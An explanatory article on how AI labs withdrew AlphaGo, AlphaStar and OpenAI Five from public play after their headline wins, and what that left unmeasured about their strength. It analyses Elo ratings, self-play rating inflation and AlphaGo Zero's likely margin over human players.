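# How AI labs left Go, StarCraft and Dota after their headline wins, and what that did to the record of progress

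## What did the labs achieve in Go, StarCraft and Dota, and how is playing strength measured?

Between 2015 and 2019, two AI labs built programs that beat some of the world's best human players at three games. DeepMind, Google's lab in London, built AlphaGo for the board game Go and AlphaStar for the video game StarCraft II. OpenAI, in San Francisco, built OpenAI Five for the video game Dota 2. Both labs then took their programs out of public play and turned to other research before anyone had established how strong the programs were or could have become.

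### The three games

Go has the simplest rules of the three. Two players, one with black stones and one with white, take turns adding a stone to the board, trying to surround empty territory and capture enemy stones. Both see the whole board. Go is hard for a program because there are about 10^170 board configurations, by DeepMind's count in *AlphaGo* (2016), too many to search one by one. Earlier programs played only as well as amateurs, and David Silver and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind wrote in *AlphaGo* that experts had expected to wait at least ten more years for one that could beat an elite professional. The AlphaGo program made the search manageable with two neural networks. A policy network picked out promising moves, so the search could ignore most of the others, and a value network estimated the winner from a given position, so the search could stop long before the end of the game.

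StarCraft II is a war game, usually between two players, each of whom picks one of three alien races (Protoss, Terran or Zerg) with its own units and abilities. The players gather resources, build bases and raise armies in real time, without turns, so a player who stops to think falls behind. Players can't see much of what the enemy does until they send a unit to scout. In *AlphaStar* (2019), DeepMind put the number of legal actions at roughly 10^26 at every step, in games that can last an hour. It compared the choice of strategy to rock-paper-scissors because no single strategy is best.

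In Dota 2, two teams of five defend bases in opposite corners of a square map, and a team wins by destroying the main building in the other base. Each player controls one hero, a character with its own abilities, and each team sees only the ground near its own units and buildings. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) counted between 8,000 and 80,000 available actions at an average step, compared with about 250 in Go and 35 in chess. They put a 45-minute game at about 20,000 steps. Before play begins, the teams pick their heroes from a pool of 117, of which OpenAI Five could handle 17. Seventeen heroes allow 4,900,896 different pairings of two teams, while the full pool allows about 2 × 10^16.

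### Timeline

- 5–9 October 2015: AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European Go champion, 5–0 behind closed doors in London.
- 9–15 March 2016: AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 world titles, 4–1 in Seoul.
- 29 December 2016 to 4 January 2017: a newer version of AlphaGo, under the online name Master, won 60 games in a row against professionals.
- 23–27 May 2017: AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world number one, 3–0 in Wuzhen, and Hassabis and Silver (2017), in *AlphaGo's next move*, announced that this was its final match event.
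- 18 October 2017: Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, presented a program that had won 100–0 against the version that beat Lee, after three days of training, and had overtaken Master after 40 days.
- 5 August 2018: OpenAI Five won a best-of-three against a team from the top 0.05% of Dota players, though OpenAI (2018) reported that the humans took the third game after the audience picked the program's heroes.
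- 22–23 August 2018: OpenAI Five lost both its games at The International, the Dota 2 world championship, to teams that OpenAI rated far stronger than its opponents earlier that month.
- December 2018: AlphaStar beat two StarCraft II professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and then, on 19 December, Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, each by 5–0.
- 24 January 2019: MaNa won a live game against a new version of AlphaStar, the program's first defeat after ten wins, as Engadget reported in *DeepMind AI AlphaStar goes 10-1 against top 'StarCraft II' pros* (2019).
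- 13 April 2019: OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning Dota 2 world champions, 2–0, and two days later OpenAI (2019) retired it as a competitor.
- 18–21 April 2019: OpenAI Five won 99.4% of 7,257 online games against the public in an event called Arena.
- 30 October 2019: DeepMind, in a second *AlphaStar* post (2019), reported that the program had reached Grandmaster, the top league of the official StarCraft II server, with all three races, and ranked above 99.8% of active players.

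### Self-play

All three projects relied on self-play, in which a program learns by playing against versions of itself. Researchers at IBM had already used this method in 1992 for TD-Gammon, a backgammon program.

AlphaGo Zero is the simplest example of learning through self-play. It began with an untrained neural network that made random moves. The program combined this network with a search algorithm and played games against itself. Training then adjusted the network to predict the moves and winners of those games more accurately. The adjusted network made the search stronger, so the next batch of games was better, and the cycle repeated. By contrast, the original AlphaGo and AlphaStar both started with human play. AlphaGo's policy network first learned from 30 million moves by human experts. AlphaStar first learned to imitate human players, which alone made it better than 84% of active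 players.

Self-play is attractive because the opponent improves along with the learner and only computing power limits the number of games. OpenAI Five played about 45,000 years of Dota in ten months. But the method has a well-known fault, which DeepMind calls forgetting. Suppose a program learning rock-paper-scissors by self-play currently favours rock. The next version learns to play paper, the one after that scissors, and a later one goes back to rock, so the program makes no progress even though each version beats the one before it.

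Both labs therefore mixed in other opponents. OpenAI Five played its latest version in 80% of training games and older versions in the other 20%. DeepMind built a "League", in which it trained "main" agents to beat everyone and "exploiter" agents only to expose the main agents' flaws. This helps prevent forgetting, but every opponent is still a product of the same training. If no version finds a particular weakness, training does nothing to remove it, and win rates between versions do not reveal it. OpenAI said it opened OpenAI Five to the public for this reason, to learn whether people could find a way to beat it reliably.

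### Elo ratings

The usual scale of playing strength is the Elo rating, which the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised for chess. A win counts as 1 point, a draw as half a point and a loss as 0. If one player's rating is d points above another's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

For a rating gap of 200 points, 10^(−0.5) is about 0.316, so E is 1/1.316, or 0.76. The stronger player should therefore score about three out of every four game points. Each further 400 points in the rating gap multiplies the odds by ten. After a game, the winner takes rating points from the loser, and takes more if the result was an upset. Over many games, these adjustments bring the ratings near values that predict the results.

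Online games use similar ratings. StarCraft II pairs players by a matchmaking rating, or MMR. OpenAI tracked its training with TrueSkill, in which a gap of about 8.3 points corresponds to an 80% win rate, the same as a gap of about 240 Elo points.

An Elo rating has meaning only within the group of players whose games produced it. Adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would change no prediction. A program that plays only its own earlier versions is therefore rated only relative to them, and it must play people, or programs that have played people, before its rating can be placed on the human scale. Elo also assumes that players can be ranked on a single scale of strength. If A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, no set of three ratings can predict all three results. This rock-paper-scissors pattern matters most in games like StarCraft II, where strategies counter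 one another.

### What an unbeaten run proves

When one side wins every game, the Elo formula can't estimate the rating gap, because no finite gap gives an expected score of exactly 1. One can still calculate a lower bound on the winner's strength.

Suppose a player has the same chance p of winning each game, independently of the other games. The chance of winning n games in a row is then p^n. The one-sided 95% lower bound on p is the value at which p^n equals 0.05, which is 0.05^(1/n). If p were any lower, a clean sweep would happen less than one time in twenty. The last column below converts each bound into an Elo gap between winner and loser.

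| Games, all won | Example | Lower bound on chance of winning a game | Lower bound on Elo gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | OpenAI Five against OG | 22% | −216 |
| 3 | AlphaGo against Ke Jie | 37% | −94 |
| 5 | AlphaGo against Fan Hui; AlphaStar against MaNa | 55% | +34 |
| 60 | Master against online professionals | 95% | +516 |
| 100 | AlphaGo Zero against the version that beat Lee Sedol | 97% | +607 |

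A 2–0 or 3–0 score alone does not rule out that the loser was the better player. It takes at least five straight wins to push the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound on the winner's chance of winning a game above one half. A single loss lowers that bound considerably, and for AlphaGo's 4–1 win over Lee Sedol it is about 34%.

These are the least favourable values consistent with the scores, and other evidence can justify a higher estimate. Most people judging AlphaGo's strength in May 2017 would count the 60 games Master had won a few months before as well as the three against Ke Jie. But the calculation also assumes that the chance of winning stays constant, and human players learn. Someone who discovers a weakness in the fourth game may well win the fifth and sixth too. Berner and colleagues similarly noted of their own result that victory in one showmatch indicates a very high level of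 skill but does not prove that a program understands the full variety of what human players can try.

The bound also applies only to the opponent in that match. AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 win is strong evidence that it was better than one older version of AlphaGo, but it doesn't establish a win rate against people, or against another team's program that plays in a different style.

### Human range, ceiling, restriction and exit

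The human range is the span of skill from a beginner to the best human player. In Go, it runs from 30 kyu, the beginner's grade, to 9 dan professional. A program that plays better than the best human by any margin is superhuman.

The ceiling of a system or method is the highest strength it would reach if training and testing went on. It may be lower than perfect play, which no opponent could improve on, because a method can stop improving well short of that. Tested strength can be lower than the ceiling, as it was for Rerun, a second Dota program that OpenAI trained from scratch after the match against OG. According to Berner and colleagues, Rerun won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five and was still improving when OpenAI stopped training it.

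A restriction is any condition that makes the tested game differ from the one professionals play, or that gives one side an unusual interface. One example is the limit of 17 heroes in Dota 2. Another is AlphaStar's interface in December 2018, which let the program read every visible unit on the map without moving a camera.

A lab exits a game when it stops producing new play that outsiders can check. DeepMind exited Go in May 2017. AlphaGo Zero appeared that October but doesn't change the date, because its published results came from games against DeepMind's own programs. DeepMind exited StarCraft II after its 2019 run on the official server and published no stronger player afterwards. OpenAI exited Dota 2 when Arena closed in April 2019. It planned to keep using the game for internal research, but that doesn't count as new play here because outsiders can't play against the result.

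### The takeoff dispute

In writing about the future of AI, takeoff means the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, and people dispute how long that period lasts and how abruptly it starts. Games came into the argument because they are among the few activities in which one rating scale can cover beginners, champions and programs, so researchers can date when programs passed through the human range. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts, in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020), estimated that Go programs took more than 30 years to get from beginner level to superhuman level, which she dated to 2017. In three days of training, AlphaGo Zero went from random moves to beating the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol, but Grace's 30 years also include all the research it took to find such a method.

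## Why did the labs stop when they did?

DeepMind ended AlphaGo's public play because it saw few higher goals in matches against people and wanted the team to work on algorithms that might help scientists. OpenAI gave less of a reason for retiring OpenAI Five. DeepMind does not appear to have announced AlphaStar's end.

### The announcements

On 27 May 2017, the day of AlphaGo's last game against Ke Jie, Hassabis and Silver called the summit in Wuzhen "our final match event with AlphaGo". They reasoned that playing the world's best players, in the country where Go began, was the most a competitive program could achieve. The team would now develop general algorithms, which they hoped would one day help scientists find cures, save energy or invent materials. They promised one more paper, on making the algorithms more efficient and easier to apply to other problems.

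That paper came out in October and described AlphaGo Zero. DeepMind had stopped public play five months before it published its strongest Go program, and no outsider ever played AlphaGo Zero. By DeepMind's own tests, its Go programs kept getting stronger after Wuzhen, though Wuzhen may have been the high point of AlphaGo's matches against people.

Before OpenAI Five played OG in April 2019, OpenAI had already decided that the match would be the program's last public event. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman told the audience this in *OpenAI Five Finals Intro*, and said that OpenAI expected to do other Dota projects. When OpenAI retired the program, it suggested that further work with Dota 2 might study how programs could learn from less data or cooperate with people. At least one more project followed, the training of Rerun.

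DeepMind gave no official date or reason for AlphaStar's exit from StarCraft. The nearest thing to a final statement is the post of 30 October 2019, in which DeepMind reported the Grandmaster result and said it hoped the techniques would advance its research in real-world domains. It did not say that AlphaStar would stop playing, so one can only infer this from the lack of a stronger player since.

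### Did the labs abandon the games?

DeepMind kept using Go to test new methods, including AlphaZero and its successor MuZero, so "abandoned" is too strong a word. Go suited such tests because DeepMind already had very strong programs to compare a new one with. *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026) describes AlphaZero as a more general version of AlphaGo Zero that taught itself Go, chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) from the rules alone.

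DeepMind did stop playing outside opponents at Go, which matters more for the record of progress. In chess, AlphaZero played Stockfish, an engine anyone can download, so outsiders had at least one familiar opponent to judge it against. In Go, they had no way to play AlphaZero or match it against their own programs.

DeepMind also kept working on games after it left Go. Having beaten everyone at Go, it moved to StarCraft II, where it had not yet done the same. DeepMind and Blizzard, the game's publisher, had released free research tools for it in 2016 and 2017, along with a large set of anonymised human replays (DeepMind, 2019). Scientific American described StarCraft II as DeepMind's next benchmark in its search for general AI.

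### What the labs released

What outsiders could measure after each exit depended on what the lab left behind.

| Program | What the lab released or opened | What outsiders could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 50 games against itself at full-length time controls; a last paper on the method; the promise of a teaching tool showing its analysis of positions | Study its style, look for mistakes, build new programs by the same method |
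| AlphaStar | Replays of its games on the official server; a paper on the method | Check how it won and lost against people |
| OpenAI Five | Four days of open play with a public leaderboard; a technical paper | Play it and look for ways to beat it, until Arena closed |

The labs did not release the trained networks' weights with any of the announcements. Weights are the numbers a network learns in training, and the programs can't run without them, so nobody outside the labs could set up a new match, change the rules or train an opponent to look for weaknesses.

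The AlphaGo games are the least useful for measuring strength because AlphaGo played both sides. Analysis with a stronger program can reveal mistakes in them, but not how AlphaGo would have answered an opponent trying to exploit it. Hassabis and Silver wanted other developers to use the new methods to build strong Go programs, but each of those programs has its own weights, so it may be stronger or weaker than AlphaGo and have different faults.

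AlphaStar's replays are better evidence because its opponents were people. But AlphaStar played anonymously, so opponents had little chance to prepare for it. A player who later spotted a weakness in a replay could not play AlphaStar again to try exploiting it.

Arena came closest to a proper search for weaknesses. OpenAI already knew that clever strategies could beat its earlier bot for one-on-one Dota. The public had about 78 hours, from Thursday evening to midnight on Sunday, to find ones that beat OpenAI Five. Anyone who found a promising strategy on Sunday had less than a day to refine it.

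### The case for leaving

Hassabis has made the clearest case for moving on. Ten years after AlphaGo won in Seoul, he wrote that he had known at the moment of the win that the technology was ready for "our real goal of accelerating scientific breakthroughs". DeepMind's best-known result since then is AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. The lab presented the first version in 2018 and a far better one, AlphaFold 2, in 2020. Hassabis says more than 3 million researchers use its free database of 200 million structures, and he and John Jumper of DeepMind shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work. If the same people and computers could have produced either AlphaFold or a few hundred more Elo points in Go, AlphaFold was the better use of them. Hassabis wrote his account knowing how well the choice had turned out, but he and Silver had given much the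 same reason in 2017.

Others thought that more wins would teach little. Morris (2017), in *Google's AlphaGo A.I. Retires After Dominating Humanity's Best Players*, wrote the day after the announcement that AlphaGo had "little left to prove". In 2026, Fast Company Middle East's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis on the long game of AI* likewise attributed the turn to science to a shortage of obvious challenges left in games. This is a good argument if the aim was to beat the best humans, as IBM had done in chess before it retired Deep Blue, but a poor one if the aim was to measure how much stronger AlphaGo was, because even a hundred more wins on equal terms would only have raised the lower bound on that margin.

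OpenAI's experience suggests another reason: a lab might well decide that it had learned the main lesson and had better uses for its computers. OpenAI had expected Dota 2 to require new kinds of algorithm, such as hierarchical reinforcement learning, which breaks a long task into smaller ones, but was surprised to find that it mainly needed scale. It attributed the difference between its losses at The International in 2018 and its win over OG to eight times more training compute. The total by then was 800 petaflop/s-days, or about 7 × 10^22 calculations. Most of the project's computing power was already going into one model, so the only way to add more was to train for longer.

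OpenAI did not give this as its reason, though. In the post retiring the program, it called Dota a more interesting and difficult research environment than the standard ones.

### The case for staying

The case against leaving is mostly that the labs had not fully answered their own questions. DeepMind wrote that it wanted to understand both the potential and the limitations of open-ended learning, the self-play approach behind AlphaStar. The Grandmaster result was good evidence of the potential, but DeepMind's own announcement quoted MaNa as saying that he could still spot some of the program's weaknesses. TLO, who had helped DeepMind set limits on the program's speed, thought that its control was excellent but not superhuman. Both players described a program that had room to improve, though neither was objecting to DeepMind's departure.

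OpenAI also left work unfinished. It had started training with more heroes, but progress was too slow and it had not yet found out why, although it believed the problem was solvable and interesting in its own right. It spent four days testing whether people could reliably beat OpenAI Five.

The arguments for leaving are about the cost of further research, but most of the missing tests only required access to the existing programs. A lab can stop improving a program and still let people play it, or it can release the weights and let others pay for the computers. Access isn't free, since OpenAI had to ask Arena players to register so that it could provide enough servers, but it costs far less than another ten months of training. It was reasonable for DeepMind to move its researchers from Go to science, but that does not explain why outsiders could no longer test its Go program.

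A lab might also prefer to stop after a win because later losses would make the win look less impressive. Neither lab gave this as a reason. It fits OpenAI poorly, because Brockman said before the first game that the event would be the last, and OpenAI then invited the public to look for weaknesses.

### Game Arena and the return to games

In August 2025, Google DeepMind returned to public games, this time with large language models. Together with Kaggle, Google's platform for data science competitions, it launched Game Arena, where models from different companies play one another. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* justified the choice by explaining that models were getting close to full marks on some ordinary tests and might have seen the answers in their training data. A game gets harder as the opponents improve, and its result is objective.

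Google wrote that specialised systems such as Stockfish and AlphaZero "would beat every frontier model without a doubt". It hoped that general models would close the gap and eventually play better than anything before them.

Game Arena began with chess, and Google promised that Go and poker would soon follow. Poker arrived in February 2026 along with Werewolf, in which players try to work out through conversation who is secretly on the other side (Kelly 2026, *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*). The technical report *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues 2026), published that September, covered those two games and chess but still not Go.

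In chess, each pair of models plays 40 games. A model receives the position and the earlier moves as text and must reply with a legal move. If it fails four times, it loses the game. The ratings are calculated from these results, with the weakest model set at 0. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first with 1325, followed by Gemini 3 Flash Preview with 1297 and OpenAI's o3 with 1009. By the Elo formula, Pro should score about 54% against Flash and 86% against o3.

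A rating of 1325 on this scale is not comparable to the same human chess rating, because no people took part. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues estimated an outside equivalent by matching the models against Stockfish at several skill levels, but cautioned that the estimate is less reliable beyond the range of those levels. Success in one game also did not reliably predict success in another. In poker, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 won 46.6 big blinds (a big blind is a forced bet, used here as the unit) per 100 hands, while Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the best at chess, lost 15.2.

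Game Arena therefore leaves open all the questions that the labs' exits raised. Its ratings compare language models with one another, and adding Go would not change that. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Lanctot, November 2026) reports on a larger suite of ten games, including board games, games with hidden information and social games. Its scheduler cut the number of games played by about 62% by giving more games to pairs whose order was still uncertain and fewer to mismatched ones. A single leaderboard combines the results, but the players are again language models.

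The design avoids some of the earlier problems. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues released full records of the games and the software that connects a model to them, so others can repeat the tests. In poker, a model plays 100 hands in a row against the same opponent and sees both players' cards after each one, which gives it a chance to learn the opponent's habits. But the record of progress can still be interrupted, because companies withdraw old models and new ones can't then play against them. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues list this as one limitation of their work. Anyone who wants to compare a new Go program with AlphaGo has the same problem.

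Other tests of general models have moved closer to the video games of 2019, but they don't measure the same thing. Engadget's *Google Gemini 4 agents just beat Minecraft with no human intervention* described four agents that took about 27 hours to finish Minecraft with no human opponent. In *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2*, McPheeters (2026) gave each language model an hour to write a program that plays StarCraft: Brood War, the predecessor to StarCraft II. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, produced programs that won only 7% of their games against three of the top human-written bots. AlphaStar played StarCraft II against people, so this result can't show whether GPT-6 Astra's programs are weaker or stronger than AlphaStar was.

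## How strong was AlphaGo Zero when DeepMind stopped testing it?

AlphaGo Zero was almost certainly stronger than any human Go player, but nobody knows by how much. DeepMind rated it at 5,185. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (2026), which describes a newer self-play program, puts top professionals at around 3,600 to 3,800. Most of that gap of about 1,400 points comes from games among DeepMind's own programs, and DeepMind published no games between AlphaGo Zero and a person, so the gap isn't a reliable measure of how much stronger AlphaGo Zero was than humans.

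### The two training runs

DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero twice, starting from random play each time, and its two best-known scores come from different runs. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, *Nature*, October 2017) reported both runs. Each network was mostly a stack of residual blocks, which are small groups of layers, so a network with 40 blocks is about twice as deep as one with 20.

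| | Three-day run | 40-day run |
|---|---|---|
| Residual blocks | 20 | 40 |
| Games of self-play | 4.9 million | 29 million |
| Training steps | 700,000 | 3.1 million |
| Match opponent | AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat Lee Sedol | AlphaGo Master, the version that won 60 online games |
| Score | 100–0 | 89–11 |
| Rating in DeepMind's final tournament | Did not take part | 5,185 |

Both matches followed the conditions of Lee Sedol's match in Seoul. Each side had two hours, then three 60-second periods, and White received 7.5 extra points, called komi, for moving second. AlphaGo Zero won using a single machine with four TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, while AlphaGo Lee used 48 TPUs spread over many machines.

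AlphaGo Lee was an older design with separate policy and value networks. Master, which AlphaGo Zero beat 89–11, was much more similar to AlphaGo Zero. It had the same network architecture, learning algorithm and search method, but it was first trained on human games and kept some hand-designed features.

Silver (2018) compared AlphaZero in Go with AlphaGo Lee and the three-day AlphaGo Zero, so the main evidence of the 40-day player's strength is still its match against Master and one internal tournament.

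### DeepMind's rating scale

The ratings come from that tournament, in which every program had five seconds per move.

| Program | Hardware | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (40 days) | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat Fan Hui | 176 graphics processors | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | not stated | 3,055 |

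Search added 2,130 points to the rating of the network alone, so the total of 5,185 depends on both the network and the amount of computing used for search. Silver and colleagues noted that AlphaGo Zero could also have run on many machines, but they chose the simplest search. The same network might have played better with more machines.

The Nature paper's formula for converting ratings into win probabilities uses an exponential function where the usual Elo formula uses a power of ten. Read literally, it gives the stronger player a 62% chance of winning at a 200-point gap, but a caption in the same paper gives 75%, in line with ordinary Elo. DeepMind's later paper on MuZero, *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), uses a power of ten in the formula. The exponential is probably a misprint, and ordinary Elo arithmetic applies.

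DeepMind connected the rating scale to human players by adding the results of two matches, AlphaGo Fan against Fan Hui and AlphaGo Lee against Lee Sedol. It also fixed the ratings of AlphaGo Fan and three older programs (Crazy Stone, Pachi and GnuGo) at the values from its previous paper. Silver and colleagues wrote that without the human results, AlphaGo's ratings would be "unrealistically high due to self-play bias".

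The scale fits human results well near Lee Sedol's level. Kirby, dfan and others put his rating at the time at 3,518 in a Go forum thread, *DeepMind give AlphaGo strength graph, and it will shock you!* By the Elo formula, AlphaGo Lee's rating of 3,739 predicts a score of 78% against him, and it scored 80%. This is not an independent test, because the match helped set the rating, but it does show that AlphaGo Lee's rating is reasonable by human standards.

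The next 1,446 rating points, from AlphaGo Lee to AlphaGo Zero, are based only on games between DeepMind's programs. Silver and colleagues did not list Master's 60 online wins or its three wins over Ke Jie among the results used to calculate the ratings.

### Why a closed group can inflate ratings

A new version of a program might learn to exploit one weakness in its predecessor without improving in any other way. It could then beat the predecessor 75% of the time, a gap of 191 Elo points, yet be no stronger against opponents without that weakness.

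A Go programmer who posts as "pasky" described the same effect in the forum thread. He wrote that a 75% win rate in self-play often became about 52% against a program by someone else. Those win rates correspond to Elo differences of 191 and 14 points. He expected a smaller effect in very strong programs but had no way to check.

The forum members were discussing a 2016 DeepMind slide showing a rating above 4,000 for the Seoul version of AlphaGo, with a warning that the ratings came from self-play. DeepMind later rated that version at 3,739 in its Nature paper, at least 260 points lower.

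An inflated self-play rating can still reflect real improvement. In a reply that Kirby and colleagues quoted, Aja Huang of DeepMind pointed out that two other Go programs, Crazy Stone and Zen, had improved in self-play and then climbed about one rank against people. He still agreed that self-play results call for caution.

Developers of later programs found similar problems. *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (2018) describes experiments on a 7×7 board with Leela Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaGo Zero, in which it was easy to find circles of three or more networks where each regularly beat the next. On the full board, Leela Zero's published ratings compared each network only with the previous best. Its developers knew the ratings were inflated, although tests against a fixed set of opponents confirmed that the program was getting stronger.

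A second paper from the same project, *SAI* (2019), links the inflation partly to gating, the practice of adopting a new network only if it beats the current one by a set margin. Some networks pass with the help of luck, so their winning scores overstate how much better they are, and these errors accumulate when the gaps between successive networks are added up. AlphaGo Zero's training also used gating. To replace the current best network, a new one had to win more than 55% of 400 games against it, which corresponds to a gain of at least 35 Elo points per replacement.

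DeepMind's ratings were partly protected against this. For the training curves, DeepMind also played the networks against outside baselines with fixed ratings. AlphaGo Zero trained only against itself, so it could not learn the particular habits of AlphaGo Lee or Master. Its wins over them are therefore better evidence of its strength than wins over its own predecessors would be, although programs with the same design can still share a blind spot.

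### What the match scores imply

An 89–11 score means odds of 89/11, or about 8.1 to 1. The Elo gap that corresponds to these odds is

400 × log10(89/11) ≈ 363

The published ratings of AlphaGo Zero and Master differ by 327 points, which predicts about 87 wins for AlphaGo Zero in 100 games. It won 89 in their 100-game match, which is close, especially since the match allowed hours of thinking and the tournament behind the ratings only seconds. Even if neither program's strength changed, 100 games can only place the rating gap within a 95% confidence interval of roughly 260 to 470 points. DeepMind's results are consistent with each other, but both figures come from games between the same two programs.

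The 100–0 score gives only a lower bound on the rating gap, the roughly 600 points calculated earlier. A gap of 700 points would produce a clean sweep about one time in six. The lower bound puts the three-day player at 4,340 or higher on DeepMind's scale, so it could have been weaker or stronger than Master, which was rated 4,858.

Large rating gaps are hard to measure directly. Master's rating is 1,119 points above AlphaGo Lee's, so AlphaGo Lee should win about one game in 630. Seeing ten such wins would take over 6,000 games. With fewer games, the estimated gap depends heavily on the statistical method and on results against programs rated between the two.

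If AlphaGo Zero's rating of 5,185 were correct on the human scale, a professional rated 3,800 would beat it about once in 2,900 games. Nobody has tested a prediction like this. The comparison also mixes recent human ratings with a scale that DeepMind tied to matches from 2015 and 2016. The gap of about 1,400 points therefore shouldn't be treated as an established fact, including in the takeoff dispute, where the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano has used these ratings.

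### The evidence from Master's games against people

The best evidence that AlphaGo Zero was superhuman is indirect and comes from Master's games against professionals. Master's three wins over Ke Jie prove little by themselves, but its 60 online wins put it at least 516 Elo points above the mixture of professionals it faced, by the bound calculated earlier.

The online games were fast, though, usually with 30 seconds or less per move. Master could search many positions in that time, while a professional had to rely mostly on instinct. The same players might have done better with several hours to think.

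The Ke Jie match helps fill this gap because he was the top-ranked player and had three hours per game. Adding his three losses to the other 60 raises the lower bound only from 516 to 525 points, but they came under slow conditions, where people had the best chance. It would be a strange coincidence if Master beat every professional at fast Go and beat Ke Jie three times at slow Go without being stronger than him.

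Ke Jie's half-point loss in the first game is weak evidence that he was nearly as strong as AlphaGo, because the program chose moves to maximise its chance of winning, not its margin, and would give up points to make a win safer. AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0, yet records of the first 20 games show two wins by half a point and two by a point and a half.

None of this gives an upper limit. Master's 60 straight wins are consistent with a lead of 800 Elo points over its opponents, which would produce such a streak 55% of the time, and also with a lead of 1,200 points, which would produce one 94% of the time.

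Grace inferred AlphaGo Zero's strength from Master's results. AlphaGo Zero beat Master in 89% of their games, which corresponds to a lead of 363 Elo points. A player 363 points behind has an 11% chance of winning, so if Master would have beaten Ke Jie in more than 11% of games, AlphaGo Zero should beat him more than half the time.

The 11% threshold is easy to accept, since the three Ke Jie games alone give a lower bound of 37%. The assumption that strength against one opponent carries over to another is more doubtful. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes programs that beat KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, over 97% of the time but lost to amateurs. Those programs were trained specifically to defeat KataGo, though. AlphaGo Zero had no comparable training against Master, and nothing in its published games suggests a trick that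 works on only one opponent. It seems unlikely that it could beat Master so heavily yet be so much worse than Master against people that it was weaker than Ke Jie.

### Had training levelled off?

AlphaGo Zero's improvement had slowed greatly by the end of the 40-day run, but DeepMind did not show that it had reached a ceiling. The program took 21 days to get from random moves to AlphaGo Master's level, gaining well over 200 Elo points a day on average. In the next 19 days it gained about 330 points, or 17 a day. The comparison is rough because DeepMind measured progress during training with 0.4 seconds per move and the final ratings with five seconds.

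This slowdown could mean that the program was approaching a ceiling, with each week of training adding less until it stopped improving. It could also mean that the program gained about 330 points each time its total training time doubled. In that case, progress would look fairly flat by day 40, since the next 330 points would take another 40 days, but the program would not be near a ceiling. Days 21 to 40 cover almost exactly one doubling, which is too little to tell which explanation is right.

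DeepMind's settings also affected how fast the program improved. After 600,000 steps, DeepMind cut the learning rate, which controls how much a network changes at each training step, to a hundredth of its initial value and kept it there. The program therefore spent the last 2.5 million of its 3.1 million steps making very small adjustments. Slow improvement may reflect the learning-rate schedule or the size of the network rather than a limit of the method.

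Another experiment in the Nature paper shows how much the network's design mattered. Silver and colleagues trained four kinds of network on the same set of games and combined each with the same search. Switching from AlphaGo Lee's older layers to residual blocks added over 600 Elo, and combining the policy and value networks into one added about another 600. The usual self-play caveat applies to these gains, but they came without new training games. The design DeepMind chose in 2017 was probably not the best possible one.

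Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, expected the method to keep improving. In an interview that Chess.com covered in *Creator David Silver On AlphaZero's (Infinite?) Strength*, he predicted that AlphaZero run with more computing power would beat the earlier system 100–0, that a still larger run a few years later would do the same to that one, and so on for at least his lifetime. He called this a falsifiable hypothesis. It can't remain true forever, because a perfect player would leave no room for improvement.

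### What DeepMind did not measure

DeepMind reported no test of AlphaGo Zero against people or a strong program from another team. DeepMind's rating scale included outside programs, but the best of them, Crazy Stone, was rated only about 1,900. AlphaGo Zero would be expected to beat Crazy Stone every time, so games between them can't help establish AlphaGo Zero's rating of 5,185.

Later estimates of how strong similar programs are have been vague. Wang and colleagues concluded that a replica of AlphaZero was at least as good as a top-200 professional and might be superhuman when it searched 800 positions per move. AlphaGo Zero searched twice as many in its training games.

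Handicap games, in which the weaker player starts with extra stones on the board, would have been a better way to measure a large gap. If one player wins every even game, a tester can add stones until the results are balanced, and the number of stones measures the gap. DeepMind did this between its own earlier programs. Andy Okun, who reported from the Wuzhen summit in May 2017, wrote that AlphaGo Fan could give four stones to the best earlier software, AlphaGo Lee could give AlphaGo Fan three, and Master was three stones stronger than AlphaGo Lee.

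Silver warned that these stones might not be equivalent to handicaps between people. Professionals at the summit suggested that a version starting with three extra stones may give its opponent many chances to catch up, because AlphaGo plays slowly when ahead. A handicap match against professionals would have avoided this problem. DeepMind did not publish one for Master or AlphaGo Zero, so no one knows how many stones Ke Jie would have needed.

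DeepMind also never let an opponent play AlphaGo Zero repeatedly to look for weaknesses. Self-play was a poor substitute, since it removes only the weaknesses that some version of the program finds. The closest thing to a list of AlphaGo Zero's failures is the 11 games it lost to Master, but Master was not set up to look for weaknesses and did not learn from one game to the next.

Nobody knows how far AlphaGo Zero was from perfect play, but its match against Master proves that it was not perfect. A komi of 7.5 rules out draws, so one colour must have a winning strategy from the first move. AlphaGo Zero lost the 11th game as White and the 14th as Black, so it lost at least one game that perfect play would have won.

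## What did later Go programs and players reveal?

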